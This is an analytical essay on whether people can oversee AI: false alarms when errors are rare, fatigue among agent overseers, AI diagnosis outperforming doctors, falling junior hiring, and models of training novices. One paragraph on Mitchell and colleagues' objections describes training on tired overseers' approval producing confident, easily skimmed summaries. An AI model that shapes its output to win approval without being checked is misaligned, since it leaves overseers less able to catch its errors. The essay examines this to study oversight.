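Whether it matters if a reviewer is good or mediocre depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI produces 1,000 outputs and a reviewer flags the ones she thinks are wrong, including 5 percent of the correct ones.

| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged | Total flags | False alarms among flags |
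|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 16 | 49 | 65 | 75% |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 49 | 59 | 83% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 97% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.0 | 49.9 | 50.9 | 98% |

At 20 errors per thousand outputs, the better reviewer prevents six more errors than the other. At two per thousand, her advantage shrinks to about half an error, and roughly 97 percent of her flags are false alarms. Her accuracy hasn't changed, but errors are now so rare that even a low false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

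A company might no longer need good reviewers for outputs where a mistake does little harm. Where one error can kill somebody, preventing half an error per thousand may still matter a great deal. The company also needs somebody competent to judge a sample of the AI's work to find out that it now makes two errors rather than 20. This could take far fewer experts than checking everything.

The table also shows why a reviewer shouldn't replace every output she flags with her own answer. In the first row the AI was right in 49 of the 65 flagged cases, so her answers would have to be right more than 75 percent of the time on these cases to improve the results. In the third row they would have to be right about 97 percent of the time. It is usually better for a flag to lead to a step that adds information, such as another laboratory test or a second reader.

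Real reviewers probably also differ in how often they raise false alarms. An expert who wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the correct outputs would raise about 12 flags in the third row instead of 51, few enough for somebody to investigate them all properly. When errors are rare, recognising sound work quickly may be as valuable in an expert as spotting bad work.

The calculation assumes that people catch the same share of errors when errors are rarer, which is optimistic. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that radiologists unconsciously change how readily they flag an image when the share of cancers among the images they read changes. A reviewer who finds that 97 of her last 100 flags were mistaken will reasonably start to flag less. Bainbridge's point about vigilance suggests that she may also stop looking closely.

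### Does overseeing AI agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight needs. An agent asks its user to approve one action after another, while producing plans, reasoning and results faster than the user can read them. Nearly all of the actions are fine, so the user starts to approve them without much thought. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. The user gradually loses track of the work and, for lack of practice, loses the skill to take over.

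Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise AI agents lose both attention and skill, but the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. People do report that supervising agents is dull and that they drift away from the code, which fits what Bainbridge wrote about monitoring. On skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on decreased critical thinking and early measurements of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that months of overseeing agents make somebody a worse overseer. As the colonoscopy studies suggested, people may do worse when AI is switched off without having permanently lost any skill. A distracted overseer needs breaks or a different task, while one who has lost the skill needs practice.

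One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues consider is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point is convincing, but the second is harder to assess because a more capable agent may be harder to follow but may also make fewer mistakes.

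Another objection is that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. They partly agree and want such tools, but they note that people rarely examine explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can anchor the reader to a wrong answer. The skin disease study supports them, since lay people deferred most to explanations written by a language model. A better display also doesn't help someone who has been approving actions for six hours. A later section covers a more ambitious answer, tools in which AI does part of the checking.

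The last objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody will need to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated. They add that developers often train models on human approval, so if tired overseers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training may produce more of them and make the next overseers' job even harder. This feedback loop is plausible, though Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential risk. It should be weaker where developers check results directly, for example by running code, than where they rely on what users liked.

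Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, their own tendency to rely on the system too much. The Act sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. The doctors in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically and were free to ignore it, yet the bad advice still misled some of them.

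Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these rules would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The current consolidated text of the Act gives the date in force for Article 14.

### When the AI is better than its overseer

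In the experiments with planted errors, the expert usually knew enough to find the right answer alone, but that is no longer a safe assumption. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case in steps, as a doctor does. It got 83 percent of very hard cases right, while general physicians who could use reference materials got 36 percent, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

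The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how 304 of these cases became a test. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A second AI, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. A third AI compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

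The comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors because specialists or teams usually handle such cases in hospitals. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) attributes this objection to TechCrunch. But the lead on emergency cases suggests that the difficulty of the journal's cases isn't the whole explanation. Another *Science* study found that even OpenAI's much older o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of problems, including real emergency cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

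A doctor who is right 36 percent of the time shouldn't overrule an AI that is right 83 percent of the time just because she disagrees, but her opinion can still be useful. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the doctor and the AI diagnose 100 such cases separately, and that the doctor is equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
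|---|---|---|
| AI right | 30 | 53 |
| AI wrong | 6 | 11 |

If the hospital always took the doctor's answer, accuracy would drop from 83 to 36 percent. But the doctor and the AI would agree on about 30 cases, and nearly all of these diagnoses would be correct, because two wrong diagnoses of a rare disease seldom match. Nearly all of the AI's 17 errors would be among the 70 or so disagreements. The doctor could therefore tell the hospital which cases don't need another test, even though she couldn't say who was right about the rest.

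The real benefit would probably be smaller, because cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for the doctor too. It would almost disappear if she saw the AI's answer first and went along with it, since her agreement would add almost no new information. In the skin disease study, people deferred to the AI more when they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis.

Doctors can also catch errors that have little to do with naming the disease. The Gatekeeper answered every question from a complete file and invented plausible results for tests the file didn't contain. On a real ward, somebody has to examine the patient and notice when the patient has misunderstood a question or the laboratory has mixed up two samples. A doctor who would never have thought of the right diagnosis can still correct a false fact before the AI reasons from it. She may also know that the patient is too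 frail for a biopsy the AI recommends.

Humans may keep an advantage in unusual cases. In the skin disease study, AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but people did much better when an image contained atypical symptoms or unrelated features. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that models were good at final diagnoses but worse at listing what else the patient might have, so a doctor who asks about alternatives may still help. This advantage could be temporary, and MAI-DxO already gives part of that job to a simulated doctor who challenges the leading diagnosis.

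The 36 percent measures how often doctors found the diagnosis themselves, so none of these figures shows how well a doctor can check MAI-DxO. Recognising that a proposed diagnosis doesn't fit may be easier. Park's report adds that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. If some of the doctors there recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, the hospital could count how many of the AI's errors they caught and how many correct diagnoses they abandoned.

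## Are the entry-level jobs that train experts disappearing?

In most of the experiments with planted errors, experience gave people some protection against an AI's mistakes, so it matters whether young people can still get the jobs that provide this experience. In the United States, the number of young people working in the occupations most exposed to AI has not kept pace with the growth of other occupations, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI has caused. There is much less evidence on whether the remaining junior jobs teach people as much as they used to.

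### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 young workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent.

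Older workers had no comparable shortfall. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 percent. Total employment at these firms also rose, by about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed group. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, but those already employed there did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs.

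How people use AI seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from Anthropic that classify what people ask its Claude models to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly had Claude do the task for them, but not in those where they mostly used it to help with their own work. This is perhaps the best reason to suspect AI as a cause, because a general slump in office work would not obviously affect the two groups of occupations differently.

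One possible explanation is that AI replaces knowledge taught in classrooms, which is most of what new graduates offer, but is less able to replace knowledge gained through practice. Experienced workers' employment did grow faster in occupations that rely more on practical knowledge. If this explanation is right, employers still want experienced people but are hiring fewer of the beginners who would become experienced. However, the evidence that AI replaces classroom knowledge is weak, because the link between such knowledge and slower entry-level growth is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of workers in an occupation who have degrees.

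### Firms that adopted AI

Comparing occupations does not show whether the firms that cut junior hiring are the ones that use AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from more than 280,000 individual firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for somebody to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7 percent of the firms but had 16 percent of the jobs.

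In a May 2026 update, they report that junior employment at adopting firms fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms in the six quarters from the start of 2023. Senior employment kept growing as before. Adopters also lost fewer juniors than other firms did, but a much larger fall in hiring outweighed this.

Automation alone does not easily explain why junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT came out, when hardly any firm could have handed junior work to it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, in which case the decline could reverse if those firms expected too much. The cause may instead be something else that affected the adopters, which were about five times as large as other firms on average and more often in information and professional services. A second comparison,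 based on when each firm first advertised for an AI specialist, is more convincing. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the two years before that date, began to fall about six months after it, and was down 8 percent after two years.

Danish data, however, suggest that chatbots have not caused a decline in early-career jobs. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including law, accounting and software development. They linked the answers to government records of pay, hours and jobs. Workers who used chatbots had about the same earnings and hours as similar workers who did not, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged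 chatbot use than at others.

This seriously challenges the view that AI caused the decline, but the two studies measure different things. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot changes an employer much less than hiring somebody to rebuild its work around AI. About 40 percent of workers at the Danish workplaces that did not promote chatbots had used them at work anyway, so the comparison group included AI users. The records also stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do much junior work. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that Lodefalk and colleagues (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations in Sweden had fallen by about 5.5 percent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers.

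### Why unemployment has barely moved

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, using the monthly US household survey. One might expect a jump if young people were losing their route into work. Recent graduates' unemployment also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

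An October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, also found no clear link between AI use and employment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). US unemployment fell to 4.03 percent that November, the lowest since January 2025 (Berger, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, 2026). Goldman Sachs expects the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, 2026). Irwin and Brown likewise suggest that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment (*1m+ missing jobs*, 2026).

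A market like this is hardest on people who do not yet have a job. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung* reports that for decades recent graduates were less likely to be unemployed than the average American worker, but they are now about a third more likely. This doesn't contradict Fairlie and Wu, who asked whether things suddenly got worse in 2026 and did not examine whether graduates were already doing badly.

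Unemployment is also a poor measure of the expert pipeline. A computer science graduate who sells phones is employed, but is not learning to judge code. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) estimated each subject's exposure to AI from the occupations its graduates usually enter, then followed graduates' jobs and pay. The Census Bureau's summary of the paper reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates in the most exposed subjects, and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because these graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

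Graduates as a whole do not seem to be leaving their fields in large numbers. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly in three years, and was higher in 2017. Both findings can be true, because the most exposed subjects account for only some graduates. Those subjects include some, such as computer science, whose graduates might later oversee AI.

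### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes and offshoring

The fall in junior hiring coincided with several other changes. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to expand. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. From 2022, American firms had to spread tax deductions for research and software costs over several years, which made programmers more expensive. Companies that had learned to manage remote staff could move work to countries with lower wages.

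Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by adjusting for other characteristics of each occupation. The table shows how much further employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap (percentage points) | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | ±7 |
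| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | 8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them include construction jobs, which AI hardly affects. But the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. The gap also kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall, which is a stronger argument against interest rates as the cause.

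Over-hiring and tax changes should have mattered most in technology, yet the results are similar without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, but the gap kept growing. Young people's employment in exposed occupations did boom during the pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points on the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, but it has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022, which leaves about 17 points that need another explanation.

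Offshoring is harder to rule out. It isn't the whole explanation, because the gap also appears in jobs that people can't do remotely and employers can't easily send abroad, such as bank teller and receptionist. But it could still explain the gap among programmers and analysts, whose work can move abroad.

Remote work may hurt beginners even if the jobs stay in the country, perhaps because training someone over video is harder. Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with payroll data and found that AI exposure still mattered. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in summer 2026 was higher where remote work was more available.

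Adjusting for education matters most for the pipeline argument, because most future experts in law, medicine or engineering need a degree. The adjustment cuts the gap roughly in half. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment has fallen overall, but the fall differs only slightly between more and less exposed occupations. The overall fall could be due to AI, if it replaces what people learn at university, or to the disruption of schooling during the pandemic. Adjusting for education would remove part of AI's effect in the first case and avoid attributing the pandemic's effect to AI in the second. These data can't show which explanation is right.

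The payroll figures may also exaggerate the national decline. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 percentage points at ADP's firms but only about 2 points in a large government survey, and a 2-point gap is small enough to be due to chance. ADP's sample leans towards large firms and leaves out new ones, which may have hired some of the missing beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI is the cause. AI probably explains part of the decline, given the pattern by type of use and what happened at the American firms that adopted it, but 19 percent would be too high a starting figure for the national decline.

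### Employers that want more beginners

Some companies say they are increasing junior hiring. In February 2026, IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for jobs that people expect AI to do. The internet company Cloudflare said in September 2025 that it aimed to hire 1,111 interns in 2026. These are plans, not counts of people hired, and the companies may have publicized them partly to attract good applicants. Other employers have cut back. Hosseini and Lichtinger quote an executive at a recruiting firm whose marketing clients "have all but stopped requesting entry-level staff".

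LaMoreaux said IBM had also rewritten its junior job descriptions to include less routine coding and more time with customers. Under IBM's plan, a new programmer might therefore find it easier to get a job there but harder to get the coding practice that used to come with it.

### Junior jobs with less to learn from

A profession can probably survive a moderate fall in the number of juniors. If it hired a fifth fewer juniors each year and the same share stayed, it would eventually have about a fifth fewer experts, and that shortage would take a decade or more to develop. If all juniors learned less on the job, the profession could have as many senior people as ever but few who could judge the work, and employment figures would not reveal the problem.

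The most direct evidence comes from job advertisements. Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to match 355,013 advertisements from 1,000 firms to a standard list of tasks. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became less common in junior advertisements at firms that adopted AI, relative to other firms. The difference in growth between the tasks least and most exposed to AI was about 15 to 17 percentage points. Senior advertisements showed no such change, and there was no sign that senior tasks had moved into junior jobs. So juniors seem to have lost some simple work without getting harder work to replace it.

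This is close to what premise 2 of the pipeline argument predicts, but the evidence isn't firm. The result is on the edge of statistical significance, and job advertisements describe what employers ask for, which may differ from what new employees do. Some tasks that AI can do, such as reformatting footnotes in a law firm, may also teach new employees little.

Software is the field with the most evidence about the work itself. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) note that language models' capabilities overlap with the tasks firms commonly give junior developers. In the surveys and interviews described earlier, developers and system administrators reported doing less fault-tracing themselves, the work from which Shen and Tamkin's programmers seemed to learn most.

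In law and finance, the evidence comes mostly from observation, such as Beane's accounts of law firms and banks. The trial with patent lawyers did not measure whether firms now give juniors fewer drafts to write, and the experiment with consultants does not show what first-year consultants now do in a typical week.

AI also creates work. Humlum and Vestergaard found that at workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with about 8 percent at other workplaces. These tasks included checking the quality of AI output and making sure it followed the rules. The figures cover Danish chatbot users in general, and juniors' new tasks may be different. A junior who checks AI output with a good supervisor might see more cases in a year than earlier juniors did. But Balepur's experiment suggested that people learn less from reviewing code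 than from writing it, so checking may not fully replace the practice juniors used to get.

### Fewer computer science students

Fewer students are also entering the pipeline. US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026). Over two years, these programmes have lost 18 percent of their undergraduates and 27 percent of their graduate students, while overall undergraduate enrolment rose slightly.

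Worry about jobs is a plausible cause. Axios' *The big college major rethink* (2026) reports that in a survey of 2,000 American students by the software company Superhuman, 22 percent said they had changed their major or concentration because of concerns about the job market. Students usually take a few years to respond to a weak job market, because they have to see how earlier graduates fare and because switching late is hard. Goldman thinks students may respond faster this time because AI gets so much attention, according to Fortune (2026).

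Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* did not find students avoiding subjects exposed to AI, and suggests that degrees may be changing to teach skills that AI complements. Computer science had been one of the fastest-growing subjects, so part of its fall may be a return to more normal numbers. The steeper drop among graduate students could have other causes, such as fewer students coming from abroad.

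Most students who started in autumn 2026 won't graduate until about 2030, so their choices cannot explain the fall in junior employment up to June 2026. But those choices could make a later shortage worse. If employers find in 2030 that they need more people who understand software, they will have fewer graduates to choose from and will have to wait years for more.

### Research inside AI companies

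AI researchers are the experts most likely to have to judge advanced AI systems, and machines are quickly taking over the junior work in their field. OpenAI (2026) estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

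Tasks of two to four hours are about what a supervisor gives a newcomer. Watching a training run is dull, but it teaches junior researchers what a healthy run looks like, which they need to know to recognise a bad one. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. The company presumably pays less than that, but a senior researcher with that much help needs an assistant less.

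These figures measure tasks rather than jobs. People chose which tasks to hand over, so the agents would not necessarily succeed on 46 percent of everything a junior researcher does. A laboratory that can run more experiments may also want more people to plan them and interpret the results. According to EconoTimes, Jason Furman, a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that a team of about ten people with AI could handle much of the council's analytical work.

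The agents still failed on more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, so someone has to notice the failures and work out what went wrong. A junior researcher could learn a lot from doing this, perhaps more than from the tasks the agents complete. But a senior researcher can usually diagnose a failure faster and will be tempted to do it herself, much as the surgeon kept the robot's controls.

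## Will employers keep paying to train novices?

Novices have traditionally paid for much of their training by doing routine work for low wages. AI can now do a lot of that work for less, so employers have less reason to hire novices, unless AI also makes trained experts valuable enough to be worth the wait. Several recent economic models show how training could collapse, but they differ on when it would, and nobody has measured the quantities that determine this. Even if training did collapse, the number of experts might hardly change for ten years.

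### How novices pay for training

In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker distinguished two kinds of training. Firm-specific training teaches skills that only the present employer can use, such as how its own billing system works. The employer can pay for this safely, because no rival will offer the worker more for knowing it. General training teaches skills that are useful anywhere, such as judging whether a contract protects the client. Once a worker has these skills, a rival can hire her at the higher wage they are worth, and the firm that trained her loses its investment. Becker concluded that firms won't pay for general training, but workers, who benefit from it, can pay for it by accepting low wages while they train.

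Later economists found reasons why firms sometimes do pay for general training, and *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) summarises them. A firm may get its money back if few employers compete for the worker, if rivals can't tell how well trained she is, or if changing jobs is difficult. Some of what an overseer of AI needs to know is also specific to one firm, such as where its data are unreliable. But most of the skill of judging a diagnosis, a contract or a program is general, so Becker's problem applies to it.

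In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives law firms as an example. A firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, which covered her salary and paid for her training before she could leave. In *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, writes that partners frequently had to redo a first-year lawyer's documents, and that firms accepted this because they were really producing future partners. Both accounts may be right, since clients may have been paying for work that partners then redid. If so, clients could stop paying as soon as they know that AI can review a contract, even if the juniors' work was never worth much.

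### When apprenticeship still pays

Garicano and Luis Rayo, an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, modelled this bargain before generative AI existed. A novice has no money and can't borrow against her future earnings. She can leave at any time with whatever she has learned. If the firm taught her everything at once, she would leave without giving anything in return, so it teaches her gradually and keeps what she produces while she stays to learn the rest.

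The firm has to give the novice some knowledge for free at the start, because someone who knows nothing produces nothing. Giving her more raises her output but leaves the firm less to sell her. In the published version of *Relational knowledge transfers*, Garicano and Rayo (2017) found that the firm profits most by teaching her just enough at the start to produce 1/*e* of an expert's output, or about 37 percent (*e* is a mathematical constant, about 2.718).

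A simplified calculation shows where this number comes from. Suppose an expert produces *Y* a year, the novice can produce *s* a year after her free lessons, and the interest rate is *r*. She can leave now and earn *s* a year, or work for nothing for *T* years and then earn *Y* a year. These options are worth the same to her when *T* = ln(*Y*/*s*)/*r*, so this is the longest the firm can keep her. Her output grows at the interest rate while she trains, so each year of her work is worth *s* in today's money. The firm's total gain is *s* × ln(*Y*/*s*)/*r*, which is largest when *s* is *Y*/*e* and training lasts 1/*r* years, or ten years at an interest rate of 10 percent. Real firms pay trainees something, so *s* and *Y* are best read as what a person produces beyond a basic living.

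*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) adds AI to the model, where it has two opposite effects. A novice who is no better than the software contributes nothing, so the firm has to teach her more for free before she is useful. As Rayo put it in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". But AI may also make a fully trained expert more productive, which gives the novice more to learn and a better reason to stay.

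The important quantity is the expertise leverage ratio, Garicano and Rayo's term for the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. (Their earlier draft divided by the output of AI alone.) If the ratio is above *e*, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. The next table applies the calculation above to invented figures, with an interest rate of 10 percent.

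| Case | Expert's yearly output | Output needed to beat AI | Ratio | Years of training | Firm's gain in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $200,000 | – | – | 10 | $740,000 |
| AI does the simplest tasks | $200,000 | $50,000 | 4 | 10 | $740,000 |
| AI does half as much as an expert | $200,000 | $100,000 | 2 | 6.9 | $690,000 |
| AI is nearly as good as an expert | $200,000 | $160,000 | 1.25 | 2.2 | $360,000 |
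| The same AI, but experts gain too | $320,000 | $160,000 | 2 | 6.9 | $1,110,000 |
| The same AI, and experts gain a lot | $480,000 | $160,000 | 3 | 10 | $1,770,000 |

In the second row, AI can do a quarter of what an expert can, and the firm loses nothing because it would have taught the novice that much for free anyway. Even when AI can do half as much as an expert, the firm's gain falls by only about 6 percent, but it falls quickly after that. If recruiting a novice and getting her started costs $400,000, the firm trains novices in every row except the fourth. An employer could therefore keep hiring juniors through several improvements in AI and then stop quite abruptly.

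The fifth row has a ratio well below *e*, yet training is more profitable than before AI. A high enough ratio guarantees that training survives, but a lower one doesn't mean it will collapse. *AI and the Future of Talent* (Garicano, 2025) therefore describes a ratio below 2.7 as a risk, especially where getting novices started is expensive.

No one knows what the ratio is in any real occupation. Garicano told the research organisation Epoch AI that the work is purely theoretical and that he hopes others will measure the ratio. Some senior AI researchers' pay has reached $100 million, which suggests that the ceiling has risen a lot in that one field. AI's abilities are changing so fast that a careful estimate of the ratio might be out of date within a year or two.

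A more basic weakness of the original model is its assumption that an expert can pass on knowledge at any speed. In the model, the novice does menial work in exchange for lessons but learns nothing from the work itself. Shorter training therefore benefits the novice, who becomes an expert in two years instead of ten. These assumptions conflict with premise 1 of the pipeline argument, that people learn to judge work by doing it. If expertise takes ten years of practice regardless of the contract, a firm in the fourth row can't shorten the training. It would have to pay the novice much of what she produces to stop her leaving, and would gain less from training her than the table suggests. The model's predictions may therefore be too optimistic for the cases in which training only gets shorter.

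### Learning from worse mentors

Training could also get worse without any novice losing her job. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which people are novices for one period and experts for the next. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. When machines take over some routine tasks, each expert needs fewer novices, so the best experts train fewer people. The novices they no longer need go to less skilled experts, who previously couldn't afford to hire anyone. Those novices learn less and later become worse mentors.

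In this model, automation raises output at once but permanently slows growth. In Ide's example, the number of novices per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2, and machines are twice as productive as novices. The ratio of output to that of an economy that did not automate is then 1.41 × 1.19 × 0.84^*t*, where *t* is the number of periods since the change. The 1.41 is the gain from better machines, and the 1.19 comes from the additional experts who can now produce. Output is 68 percent higher at first, but the ratio falls by 16 percent each period, and after three periods output is just below that of the other economy. Ide's discount rate implies that a period is about ten years, so the loss would take roughly thirty years to show.

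The result depends on wages having a floor of zero. Novices would pay to work with the best experts, but they have no money and can't borrow because lenders can't repossess skills. The best experts therefore ignore part of the value of their teaching to later generations, and automate too much. If novices could pay, they could keep the training places that are worth more than the automation that would replace them. The result also depends on each expert overseeing a fixed amount of work. If AI saved the best experts enough time to run more projects, they might take on more novices in total, which would speed up growth. Growth would also speed up if technology created new tasks for novices.

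Ide thinks the early evidence on junior hiring fits the pessimistic case better, but acknowledges that it doesn't show where the displaced juniors went. There are only anecdotal reports of graduates moving to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. The assumption that good mentors matter has better support. Ide cites Emanuel and colleagues (2026), who found that young engineers at a large company got more feedback and later wrote better code when they sat near experienced colleagues.

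### Traps and knowledge loss

In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (2026), Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues assume instead that workers learn from the tasks they perform, so they learn faster when AI leaves them more tasks. Experienced managers use the same technology to create new tasks. If people can learn enough on the job, the economy can settle into either of two states. In one, cheaper AI helps managers create more work for juniors, who learn faster and become better managers. In the other, cheaper AI takes over the juniors' tasks and fewer people learn, which leaves less managerial skill for creating new work. At the extreme, nobody learns anything on the job, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap.

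Firms' profits are about the same in or out of the trap, and workers bear nearly all the loss, so employers would have little reason to lead the economy out of it. A single firm would also gain little by training more people, because the skills are useful throughout the industry and its own decisions barely affect how skilled the industry's workers are. This is more pessimistic than Garicano and Rayo's conclusion, in which a firm trains as long as the bargain covers its cost. The difference comes from the link between today's junior tasks and tomorrow's managers. Afrouzi and colleagues show that the trap is possible but do not estimate how close any economy is to it.

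Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model how a society can lose shared knowledge. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), an appraisal of their work, explains that when people work something out for themselves, they improve their own decisions and also add to what everyone knows. An AI agent can supply the answer without adding to that shared knowledge. If people then make much less effort, shared knowledge can shrink to a permanently low level. More accurate AI may then leave people worse off, even though each of them was right to use it.

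One objection in the appraisal is that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge, which is hard to accept now that AI agents complete research tasks. Another is that the model's result depends on how far people reduce their effort when AI is available, which nobody has measured. The drop in effort probably varies a lot from person to person, as it did in the experiments on learning. There is some evidence of a loss on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The appraisal cites a 25 percent decline in public knowledge sharing there, but people who stopped posting may still have learned as much in private.

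### Why a shortage would take decades to appear

None of these models predicts how soon a shortage of overseers would arrive, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea. Suppose an occupation takes in 100 novices a year, who need 10 years to become experts and then work for another 25, so it has 2,500 experts. Now suppose employers halve the intake, or keep hiring 100 novices a year but half of them never acquire the skill because AI does the work that would have taught them.

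| Years after the change | Experts if intake halves | Experts on paper if half never learn | Number of these able to oversee AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| 35 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 1,250 |

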